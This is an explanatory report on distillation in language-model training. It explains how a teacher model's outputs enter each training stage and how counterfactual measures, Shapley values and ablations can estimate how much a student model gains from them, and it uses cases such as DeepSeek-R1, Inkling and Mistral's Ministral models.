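# Measuring how much one model's capabilities owe to another model's outputs

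## Where another model's outputs enter training

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models, to give a new model worked answers to imitate, and to merge several specialised models into one. Some also train on the outputs of a competitor's model, which has led to disputes between companies and between the US and Chinese governments.

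The central question in those disputes is often how much the student gained. That depends on the form of the teacher's outputs and the stage of training at which they were used, so this report explains training first.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To train it, a developer takes existing text and checks, at each position, how much probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. If that probability is p, the loss at that position is −log p, which is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An optimisation algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of positions.

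Training updates the student's parameters by the same rule whether a person or another model wrote the text. This is true whether the developer included the model's text on purpose or collected it from the web without knowing it.

### The narrow and the loose sense of distillation

The term "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. To transfer what a large model had learned into a small one that was practical to deploy, they trained the small model on the large model's full set of probabilities, not only on the correct answers. An image classifier that recognises a BMW also gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities carry information about how the classifier generalises that the label "BMW" does not contain. Since probabilities so close to zero hardly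 affect training, they first flattened the distribution by dividing the scores used to compute it by a constant called the temperature.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large teacher network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller student network, trained normally, made 146. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's flattened probabilities, it made 74. The student had no other protection against overfitting in either run, so another remedy might have closed part of the gap. In a further experiment, every image of a 3 was removed from the student's training data. After a correction to one parameter, tuned on the test set, the student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in that set. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. An inspector who sorted the student's training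 examples by digit would have found no 3s and wrongly concluded that the student had learned nothing about them.

In a language model the same method works token by token. Let q(v) be the teacher's probability for token v, and p(v) the student's. The distillation loss at one position is

Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Developers often add it to the ordinary next-token loss, with a weight of α (between 0 and 1) on the divergence and 1 − α on the next-token loss.

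That is distillation in the narrow sense. The term is now commonly used in a looser sense, in which the developer obtains text from the teacher and trains the student on it with the ordinary next-token loss. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese developers of distillation, defined it as training a less capable model on a stronger one's outputs. That definition is too restrictive, because the teacher need not be stronger, as the experiments below show. Teacher data is the part of the student's training data that the teacher generated.

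The two senses are closely related. If the text consists of tokens drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, the student's average next-token loss on it equals the divergence above plus a constant that the student cannot change. Training on enough such text therefore pushes the student towards the same probabilities, but with more noise, because each position shows one sampled token instead of the whole distribution. In practice developers also filter the text, for instance by keeping only correct answers, so the student learns to match the teacher's filtered outputs.

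An ordinary paid interface usually allows only the loose kind of distillation, because it returns just text. The narrow kind needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Mistral's small Ministral 3 models have a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, *Ministral 3*, 2026), so an interface that returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens would still omit nearly all of them. The narrow kind also requires the teacher and student to have compatible vocabularies. Hugging Face's overview *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) classes probability matching as "white-box", meaning that it requires access to the teacher's internals, and training on generated text as a method that "works black-box".

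### Pretraining

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a vast body of general text. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues put the size of that text at 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. Most of a model's command of language and factual knowledge comes from this stage. The developer can bring in a teacher model here by adding documents that a model wrote or rewrote, or by keeping the human text and training the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on it.

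Mistral started with its own Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, removed layers and dimensions to leave 14 billion, and then trained the smaller model to match the original's probabilities. It repeated the process to get models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. This took 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter model closely matches Mistral Small 3.1. The teacher mainly helped reduce the amount of training needed, although some of that reduction must come from the inherited parameters rather than from matching probabilities.

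In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student from scratch on 50 billion tokens, with each of 24 teachers and with none, keeping the data order and random seed fixed. A teacher of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 1.5 percent over the run without a teacher. A smaller, less trained teacher raised it by 1.3 percent. A same-size teacher trained on 300 billion tokens raised it by 4.3 percent, while an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on as many tokens raised it by 2.8 percent. Lu and Liu picked the best of six values of α for each kind of evaluation, which somewhat inflates the small gains, but they report the same findings with a single value per teacher.

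Mistral also found, at a larger scale, that its stronger Mistral Medium 3 was a worse teacher in pretraining than Mistral Small 3.1. A teacher's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much a student learns from it. Lu and Liu generally found that matching the teacher's probabilities alone worked worse than combining this with the ordinary loss, while Mistral found it worked better, possibly because Mistral's students started as parts of their teacher.

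### Mid-training

Many developers now add a mid-training stage, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller collection of selected text rich in mathematics, code and instructions. A teacher model's outputs can enter in the same ways as in pretraining, but their effect can differ. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, used the same data mixture at both stages. They trained 1-billion-parameter students from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and trained a model that had already been through 4 trillion tokens on 60 billion more. In the students trained from scratch, moderate matching of a teacher's probabilities tended to improve both reasoning and factual recall. In the previously trained student, it improved reasoning, but recall did not reach the level achieved by plain next-token training at any setting.

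The proposed explanation is that teachers are much more confident about the next step in a calculation than about the next name in an encyclopaedia article. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67 percent of the facts about which the teacher was most confident and 5 percent of those about which it was least confident. The facts the student had yet to learn were therefore mostly ones the teacher was unsure of, and for those the push towards the correct token was only about half as strong as in ordinary training.

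These models are small, and the teacher supplied probabilities for existing text, so the result may not hold for text that a teacher wrote. It does fit Mistral's comparison of two versions of one teacher in pretraining. The version already tuned to follow instructions produced a student that was better at mathematics and code, with a negligible difference in knowledge. The same teacher can raise one capability and hold back another, so a single figure for what a student owes its teacher would hide these differences.

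### Supervised fine-tuning

After these stages, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it to reproduce example answers to prompts, still by next-token prediction. This is the most natural stage for using a teacher model's outputs, because good answers are expensive to write by hand and a capable model can produce them in bulk. For reasoning models, the example answers include long worked solutions, called reasoning traces.

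The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the usual process. Alibaba's team collected problems with checkable answers, used one of its older models to discard the easy ones, and had another, QwQ-32B, write several solutions to each of the rest. The team removed solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed, then trained the new model on a selection of those that remained. It wanted to teach the model patterns of reasoning, but preferred to use few examples and training steps to leave room for improvement in the next stage. DeepSeek did something similar with other companies' models when it fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on traces from its own R1.

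In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert says teacher data is mainly used at this stage and in mid-training, and he thinks it unhelpful to separate the two. He says such a dataset has around a million prompts, and that the reasoning traces matter so much that developers work around the intended behaviour of commercial interfaces to get them. He expects the benefit to be largest when a model enters a new domain. He also reports that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that people wouldn't expect. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than an experimental result, and Mistral's experience partly contradicts it, since its students did benefit from the stronger teacher in post-training (everything after the base model).

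### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In the last stage, the student generates its own training text. It attempts each problem many times, a program checks each result (for example, by comparing a number with the correct answer or running tests on code), and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. For the largest Qwen3 model, 170 training steps on 3,995 problems raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1.

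When the student model writes its own answers and a program marks them, a teacher model contributes less, but it can still contribute. It may have written the examples that first taught the student to attempt such problems. Mistral found that its 3-billion-parameter model became verbose and repeated itself endlessly after plain fine-tuning on traces. Matching the probabilities of another Mistral model during fine-tuning reduced this and made the later reinforcement learning more stable. A second model can also grade answers that no program can check. Alibaba had an older Qwen model score responses against reference answers, and Mistral used a language model to mark responses against a list of criteria. Lambert doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models as graders, because graders are messy and those models would be too expensive.

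On-policy distillation combines elements of imitation and reinforcement learning. The student writes an answer, and the teacher's probabilities provide a correction at every token, whereas a reward would give one number for the whole attempt. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models this way, after a first round on teacher-written answers, using a tenth of the computing time that its full four-stage process needed. Hugging Face lists DeepSeek, Xiaomi's MiMo and Nvidia among the developers that use the method to merge specialist models into one, usually with teachers that are versions of the same model and no larger than the student. This form of the method requires the teacher's probabilities, so a customer who gets only text from a paid interface cannot use it.

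### An openly declared case

Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" in the same post that accuses its competitors, and notes that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models. Some distillation also uses another company's models. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026), Musk conceded in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

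The clearest voluntary disclosure concerns Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on July 15, 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions only that some training data was "synthetically generated or augmented". According to the announcement, the company pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then ran a first round of supervised fine-tuning on data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". Kimi K2.5 comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and "open-weights" means that anyone may download its parameters. Thinking Machines Lab says this step took a small fraction of the computing power and that most went to reinforcement learning, where reasoning scores kept rising over more than 30 million attempts.

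Although the teacher, the training stage and the rough amount of computing power are known, it is still impossible to say how much Inkling's capabilities owe to Kimi K2.5. The examples from Kimi K2.5 accounted for a small share of the computing power, but the reinforcement learning that followed may have worked only because of them. Or they may have been a convenience that a few weeks of other work could have replaced. The published scores do not settle the question. Inkling and Kimi K2.5 are nearly level on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair (77.6 against 76.8 percent), which could reflect inheritance or merely similar methods. Inkling leads by 63.8 to 51.3 on Terminal Bench, where a model works at a computer's command line, but it might still have scored lower without Kimi K2.5's examples.

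How much a model gained from another model's outputs may not matter for some purposes. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture investor Sequoia Capital says it is beside the point how much of Inkling came from Kimi, because its interest is in the route being lawful, while equivalent use of GPT or Claude outputs is prohibited. But the same essay makes a claim about amount when it says distillation accounts for a "meaningful share" of the advantage Chinese models hold over American open ones. Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, calls the size of the benefit to Chinese laboratories the core question and thinks it is shrinking as reinforcement learning grows. Neither Sequoia nor Lambert offers a training run without the teacher's outputs. Knowing that a developer used teacher data does not establish how much the model would lose without it, which has to be measured separately.

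## Defining the contribution to be measured

The contribution of a teacher's data is the difference between the student's score on a test and the score it would have had if the developer had not used that data. That alternative never happened, so whoever measures the contribution has to specify it. They must choose the capability and its test, what the developer would have done instead, what stays the same in both cases (tokens, computing power, money or calendar time), and the unit of the result. Two analysts can make different choices and get answers that differ several-fold without either making a mistake.

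In an invented example, a developer trains a student on data from two teachers, A and B, and the student scores 62 out of 100 on a test. It would score 40 with neither teacher's data, 60 with A's alone and 58 with B's alone. A's contribution is 3, 4, 12 or 20 points, depending on which question is asked.

### The capability and the test

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed a general method for valuing training data, and pointed out that the value of data depends on the learning algorithm, the rest of the data and the measure of performance. They applied the method to patient records from 22 British health centres to measure how much each centre's records helped a model predict disease. Nottingham's records had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, probably because age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole but did not differ significantly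 between Nottingham patients with and without the diagnosis.

DeepSeek's work on its R1 reasoning model is closer to distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from its base model by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek then collected worked solutions from R1-Zero, used human annotators and another of its models to make them more readable, and fine-tuned the same base model on a few thousand of the results. The fine-tuned model scored 71.7 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6 for R1-Zero. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, it scored 59.0, compared with 77.9 for R1-Zero. An average of the two tests would show a gain of only about 3 points.

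That compares a student with its teacher rather than with the same student trained without the teacher's data. The base model scored 15.6 on the AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training. The fine-tuned model scored 43 points higher than the base model and 19 points lower than R1-Zero.

The choice of test should depend on why the analyst is measuring the contribution. Someone worried about cyberattacks needs a test of hacking, and a company that fears losing customers needs a test of the tasks customers pay for. A broad average is less sensitive to the quirks of one benchmark, but it is better to measure each capability separately first, because an analyst can't recover the separate results from the average. If the overall score is an average of several tests, the contribution to it is the average of the contributions to each, so the analyst can calculate it later.

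### Removal and replacement

In the removal counterfactual, the developer takes out the teacher data and does not replace it. Without A's data, the student's score falls from 62 to 58, so A's contribution is 4. Researchers call this the leave-one-out value. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats a version of it as the natural ground truth, namely the change in the model's loss on a test example if some part of the data had not been available for training. Removal is attractive because anyone with the data and the training code can carry it out without guessing how the developer would have behaved.

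But developers rarely leave such a gap. In the replacement counterfactual, the developer fills it with the best other data or training available to it. Suppose the developer could have reached 59 by keeping B's data and replacing A's with text from its own model. A's contribution under replacement is then 62 − 59 = 3. If the developer picks its best option, this figure can't exceed the removal figure, because leaving the gap empty is one of the options.

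Measured by replacement, the contribution can be much smaller, or negative. *Beyond Stochastic Exploration* (2026) compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter student on search tasks that need several steps of reasoning. One learned from "experiences" it had generated itself, the other from those of a much larger model, Qwen-Max, and both then went through the same reinforcement learning. The student did about 1.2 percent better on average with its own material. Qwen-Max's contribution under replacement was therefore slightly negative, however much the student would have lost with no such material at all. This is one method and one small student, but Lu and Liu's pretraining experiments also suggest that the contribution can be small. Replacing their same-size, equally trained teacher with the smaller, less trained one would have made the student only about 0.2 percent worse.

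Replacement is the more useful alternative for policy, because a government considering whether to cut off a teacher wants to know what the developer would do next. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) asks whether open-weight models that anyone can already download would provide the same uplift as American commercial ones. Inkling's use of Kimi K2.5 as a teacher suggests that an open-weight teacher is at least workable, although nobody has published how Inkling would have performed with a stronger one.

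The same teacher data could also contribute much more at one company than at another, because developers differ in what other data they have. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that laboratories inside large Chinese technology groups can draw on real usage data from sister businesses, and would therefore lose less than independent laboratories if they lost access to the teacher model's outputs.

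The contribution also depends on which teachers the restriction covers. If a rule barred both, B's data could not partly make up for the loss of A's. Suppose the student would have reached 55 with the developer's own text alone. The joint contribution of A and B is then 7 under replacement, compared with 22 under removal.

Replacement depends on a judgement about what the developer could have done instead, and the people who know most about that are usually parties to the dispute. A developer accused of distillation has reason to claim it had good substitutes, which its accuser has reason to deny. Removal gives a figure that both sides can reproduce, so it is worth reporting even when replacement is the real question.

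### Dividing the gain between teachers

The removal figure of 4 points for A assumes that B's data stays. Adding A's data first, with neither teacher's data already present, would have gained 60 − 40 = 20 points. For B, removing the data loses 2 points and adding it first gains 18. The two removal figures add up to 6 and the two add-first figures to 38, while the full gain from both teachers is 22.

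The mismatch comes from overlap. A's data alone raises the score by 20 points and B's alone by 18, but together they raise it by only 22, not 38. Either teacher could have supplied 16 of those 22 points, while 4 need A's data and 2 need B's. Measuring the loss when a teacher is removed credits neither with the 16 shared points, and measuring the gain when each is added first credits both with all 16.

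The Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games, splits the difference. It takes every order in which the sources could have arrived, records how much each source adds when its turn comes, and averages. With two sources there are two orders. A adds 20 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 12. B's is the average of 18 and 2, which is 10. The values add up to the full 22, and with two sources this amounts to dividing the 16 shared points equally. For n sources, let v(S) be the student's score after training with the set of sources S. The Shapley value of source A is

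(1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

summed over every set S of the other sources, including the empty one. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

The main argument for the Shapley value is a uniqueness result, which *Data Banzhaf* (2022) summarises. It is the only rule that meets four fairness conditions: a source that never changes the score gets zero; two sources that always add the same amount get the same value; if the overall score is a sum of separate scores, each source's value is the sum of its values for those scores; and the values of all the sources add up to the whole gain. Ghorbani and Zou derived their formula from only the first three conditions, but these are not sufficient, because leaving out each source in turn also satisfies them. The fourth condition rules out that method here, because the values it gives, 4 and 2, do not add up to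 the whole gain of 22.

Whether to accept that condition depends on the purpose. Someone dividing royalties needs shares that add up to the sum available. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed such shares for copyright owners in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. They pretrained a 410-million-parameter language model on general web text, treated five other collections as the property of five owners, and fine-tuned the model on different combinations. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts got the highest value, and the proceedings of the European Parliament got a negative one. Their score v was the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce that text, so it measures responsibility for a particular output, whereas disputes over distillation are mostly about capabilities.

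The student would have scored 58 if the developer had dropped A's data and 59 if it had replaced that data. No scenario in the example lowers the score by 12 points, so a share of 12 points is the wrong answer for someone asking what would have happened without A.

The Shapley value also divides the entire gain among the teachers, giving no credit to the developer's training method for turning text into a better score. *Who's responsible?* (2019) extends it to give the designer of the learning algorithm a share. Exact values are also hard to compute, because the example needs four trained models and each extra source doubles the number. In practice, people use algorithms that estimate the values.

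| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much would the student lose if the developer dropped A's data and kept B's? | 62 − 58 | 4 |
| How much would A's data add for a developer with no other teacher? | 60 − 40 | 20 |
| What is A's share if the shares must be even-handed and add up to the full gain? | average of 20 and 4 | 12 |
| How much did the developer gain from A's data over its next-best option? | 62 − 59 | 3 |
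| How much do both teachers' data add together? | 62 − 40 | 22 |

### When two sources each look worthless

An outcome is overdetermined when more than one cause was enough to produce it. The 16 shared points in the example are overdetermined, and overdetermination increases as sources become more alike. Suppose the developer also has a second copy of A's data, perhaps because two contractors bought the same answers. If the developer drops either copy, the other remains and the score stays at 62. Each copy therefore has a removal value of zero, although dropping both would lower the score by 4 points.

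*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) uses a simplified model in which the data falls into groups and the student can learn all the information in a group from one example. It proves that if every group has at least two examples, each example has a removal value of zero, even though the dataset as a whole accounts for everything the student knows. The Shapley value instead divides each group's worth equally among its examples.

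Two strong teacher models may well give similar solutions to the same mathematics problems. A developer that used both could then truthfully say that removing either one alone made no difference. The remedy is to remove similar sources both separately and together, and to report both results. Adding up scores for single examples is no substitute. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* notes that this ignores interactions between examples and can count near-duplicates more than once.

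Shapley values can reward a source for duplicating its data. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers with identical data, who each get half the payment. If one of them lists a second copy, that seller's share rises to two thirds, though the buyer's model is no better. In the running example, a copy of A's data would raise A's total from 12 points to about 14.7 and cut B's from 10 to 7.3. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that the Shapley value has this flaw whenever copies add nothing and sources have diminishing returns, and that the leave-one-out value does not.

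In a dispute over distillation, the way an analyst groups the data can change the result even if nobody adds copies. For example, counting A's mathematics and code answers as two sources may give a different total for A than counting them as one. The safest course is to group the data by the company whose contribution is in question, and to fix the groups before calculating anything.

### What stays fixed, and the unit of the answer

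Plain removal of A's outputs keeps the rest of the training recipe the same but reduces the amount of training. If A and B each supplied half of the fine-tuning data, the student trained without A's data, which scored 58, saw half as many fine-tuning tokens as the student that scored 62. Some of the 4 points credited to A may then come from the extra volume. Holding tokens fixed, by drawing more text from B, tests whether A's text helped more than the same amount of B's. The comparison has to be made within the stage where the developer used the data, because such data is a tiny share of all training tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, while DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion.

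If the alternative to the teacher's data is more reinforcement learning, equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal computing power, because the student must generate many attempts at each problem. For a developer short of chips, it makes more sense to hold computing power fixed. An analyst must then decide whether to include the computing power that the teacher's owner used to train the teacher. Leaving it out describes the student developer's position accurately, but it also ignores the computing power that distillation lets the developer avoid using.

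Money matters most when human work replaces the teacher's outputs. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, holds that experts in China could supply data as good as what Western data brokers sell. It suggests that Chinese laboratories distill because distillation is vastly cheaper and needs fewer tokens for much of the same quality, though the author admits to not knowing the Chinese data market well. If the suspicion is right, the teacher's contribution could be close to zero for a developer with unlimited funds and large for one with a fixed budget. All developers have budgets, so money is usually the most realistic thing to hold fixed when replacing the teacher's outputs, but outsiders seldom know the prices.

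Calendar time is the right choice when the concern is who gets a capability first. Even when that is not the concern, the definition needs a deadline, because most developers could probably replace any one teacher's data given enough years, and the contribution would shrink towards zero.

The unit also depends on what is held fixed. The contribution is measured in benchmark points if resources are held fixed, and in resources saved if the score is. Suppose that without A's data, the developer's model would score 58 instead of 62, and that doubling the computing power would make up the difference. A's contribution is then 4 points at equal computing power, or a halving of the computing power needed to score 62.

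Points are the easiest measure to obtain, since they require only the student's score and the score in the alternative, but they are hard to compare. A rise from 94 to 98 may be much harder to achieve than one from 58 to 62, and 4 points on a mathematics test have no fixed relation to 4 points on a coding test.

Savings in computing power seem easier to compare and are directly relevant to policies such as chip export controls. Estimating them requires a curve showing how the score rises with computing power, and the result still depends heavily on the test. When Epoch AI looked at Qwen2.5 models distilled from R1, the apparent saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and several orders of magnitude on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Based on wider evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guessed that the overall saving was several-fold. That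 evidence included the open model Olmo 3, which matched or beat competing models with a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training. It also included OpenAI's "mini" models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is unclear how savings in tokens or parameters translate into savings in computing power.

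The gap between models is easiest to understand in months, but that unit is also the easiest to misuse. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. Both figures compare existing models, but measuring how much time distillation saved Moonshot would require knowing when it would have reached the same score without distillation.

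In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) raise a similar objection. They would rather ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They therefore separate the capabilities that China owes to its own computing power, talent and data from those it derives from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. This helps to specify the alternative scenario, but the separate contributions need not sum to the total. Smuggled chips may add more capability when a developer has good teacher data to train on, and two American teacher models may contribute less together than the sum of their separate contributions.

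### Influence that a count of teacher data misses

All these calculations start from a list of the text that the teacher generated for the student. A teacher can also affect a student in ways that leave little or no trace in that list.

One model can contribute to another by grading answers, as the models that scored answers for Alibaba and Mistral did. DeepSeek used its own model, DeepSeek-V3, in this way when training R1 to be helpful. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, and DeepSeek kept the pairs with a clear winner. It then used 66,000 pairs to train a reward model, which scored R1's answers. V3's comparisons therefore shaped R1's behaviour without R1 imitating any text from them. An earlier DeepSeek model also wrote programs that generated test cases for coding problems, which helped determine which of R1's programs counted as correct.

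A developer can measure the contribution of a filter, which only discards bad examples, by removing it and training the student on everything. This usually doesn't work for a grader, because reinforcement learning cannot run without a reward. The grader's contribution has to be measured by how much worse the student would be with the next-best grader.

Grading also makes the number of exchanges between two companies a poor measure of contribution. Sokhansanj cites Anthropic's figures of 150,000 exchanges with Claude for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, and notes that DeepSeek's models are still among China's most powerful. That is a fair reason to doubt that distillation explains everything, but an exchange may yield a long worked solution or a one-word verdict, and a few well-chosen exchanges could matter more than millions of others.

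Teacher text can also reach the student through the public web. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek responded in the supplementary material to the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published that year. It wrote that it had pretrained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have acquired knowledge indirectly. It denied intentionally including synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. DeepSeek did not publish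 its training data with the paper, so readers cannot check its denials or find out how much model-written text the data contained.

This text could matter a lot even if DeepSeek's account is entirely accurate. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that reinforcement learning needs a model that already guesses fairly well, because it works by rewarding correct attempts. The base model may have guessed well partly because its pretraining data included answers written by other models. DeepSeek credits the large amount of mathematics, code and reasoning in that data for the model's ability to propose plausible solutions.

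In the running example, the student's starting score of 40 may therefore already include a contribution from A that none of the figures so far would capture. To measure it, the developer would have to find A's text among trillions of tokens, remove it and pretrain again. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the purpose. An account of everything the student gained from A should include what it learned from A's text on the web, but an estimate of what blocking the developer's accounts would achieve should not, because the web pages would still be there. Learning from the web can also hide the effect of deliberate distillation, since a student that has already seen A's solutions there may lose little when the developer removes them from fine-tuning.

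Finally, the teacher may have learned from another model. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, which developed Inkling's teacher, Kimi K2.5, of distilling Claude. The accusation concerns the company and does not establish that Kimi K2.5 in particular learned from Claude. If Kimi K2.5 did, some of what Inkling gained from it may have originally come from Claude, and a search of Inkling's training data for text by Claude could miss that contribution.

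Suppose B had also learned from A's outputs, and that without them B would have written poorer text and the student would have scored only 51. Removing A's data only from the student's training still lowers the score by 4 points. Removing A's influence at both steps lowers it by 62 − 51 = 11 points, but measuring this requires retraining B as well as the student.

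## Training with and without the teacher's outputs

The most direct way to measure a teacher's contribution is to train the student again without the teacher data and compare the two models' scores. This is an ablation, a repeat of a run with one ingredient removed or changed, and each version of the run is called an arm. It requires the training data, the code and enough chips, which usually only the developer has.

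### The procedure

A careful ablation has seven steps:

1. Start every arm from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the student from just before the developer first used the teacher data.
2. Mark the teacher data, recording which model wrote, rewrote or selected each example.
3. Choose one or more control arms, in which the student trains on nothing, on human answers, on its own correct answers or on another teacher's answers instead.
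4. Match the training tokens or the computing power across the arms, and put the same effort into tuning each one.
5. Repeat each arm with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the data and other matters of chance.
6. Put every arm through the same later training, including any reinforcement learning.
7. Test every arm with the same prompts, and report the difference for each capability with an interval that shows its uncertainty.

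The checkpoint determines how much training the developer has to repeat. If the teacher's text enters only at fine-tuning, the developer can reuse the pretrained model. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of training R1 from its base model at $82,000 (41,000 GPU hours), not counting R1-Zero and the examples DeepSeek prepared. A large company could afford to repeat that several times. Teacher text in the pretraining data is a much bigger problem, because the developer has to pretrain again to remove it.

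Marking the data is hard because several models may have worked on one example. For instance, R1-Zero wrote the first few thousand examples for R1, but annotators and another model then rewrote them. The control arm should contain R1-Zero's raw text if the aim is to measure what the rewriting contributed, and neither the raw nor the rewritten versions if the aim is to measure what R1-Zero contributed. The developer can run both ablations only if it kept the earlier versions.

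If a teacher's text reached the checkpoint through the web, every arm includes it, so the comparison doesn't measure its effect. One partial check is to use a base model too old to have been trained on such text. DeepSeek did this with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. A model can therefore gain a good deal from reinforcement learning without having been trained on a reasoning model's traces, although this one may have been trained on answers from ordinary chatbots.

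The interval in the last step has to cover two kinds of chance. One comes from the choice of test questions, and analysts can reduce it by comparing the arms question by question, so that a hard question counts equally against both. The other comes from training, because the same recipe with a different seed gives a slightly different model. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and each arm has K runs, the standard error of the difference from this source is

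σ √(2/K).

With σ at 2 points and three runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. The 95 percent interval extends about 4.5 points on either side, because three runs per arm give only a rough estimate of σ. In the invented example, removing A's data lowered the student's score by 4 points. Three runs per arm could not distinguish that loss from zero, whereas ten would narrow the interval to about 1.9 points on either side. Many published comparisons have only one run per arm, which gives no information about this source of error.

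### The student before distillation

The easiest control arm to include is the student before fine-tuning, since it needs no training, yet researchers often leave it out. Some earlier experiments on whether a very strong teacher suits a small student compared students only with each other, after distillation. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) revisited those experiments using the same published data, model-written solutions to problems from the MATH training set. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 students with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and also compared them with the same models before fine-tuning.

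On five mathematics benchmarks, most of the students did worse after distillation than before. The earlier experiments were therefore mostly comparisons of how much each teacher harmed the students. A proposed remedy for mismatched teachers and students also seemed to work, largely because its settings reduced the number of parameter updates and so did less harm. This is a good reason to match the number of updates, as well as the number of tokens, across training runs.

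Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that the students already reasoned well and that fine-tuning overwrote some of what they knew. If so, the negative result applies to these checkpoints, not to the teachers' solutions in general. A raw base model, which does not yet answer questions reliably, might have gained a lot from the same text. An accused developer and its accuser could run honest ablations and get results with opposite signs because they started from different checkpoints. The right checkpoint to use is the one the developer started from.

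The same researchers then tested distillation on tasks where they expected it to help. They chose 15 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, because the teachers outscored the students on them by more than 30 percentage points on average. With Qwen2.5 teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation consistently improved the students on 11 of the 15 tasks. With a second pair of teachers, one of which wrote much longer solutions, it did so on 10. These proportions are weak evidence about capabilities in general, because the tasks were selected for having room for improvement. The results do show that a teacher's outputs can improve one kind of reasoning and worsen another.

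*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the distilled student, step by step, with both the teacher and the student before distillation to identify which behaviour came from the teacher and which the student already had.

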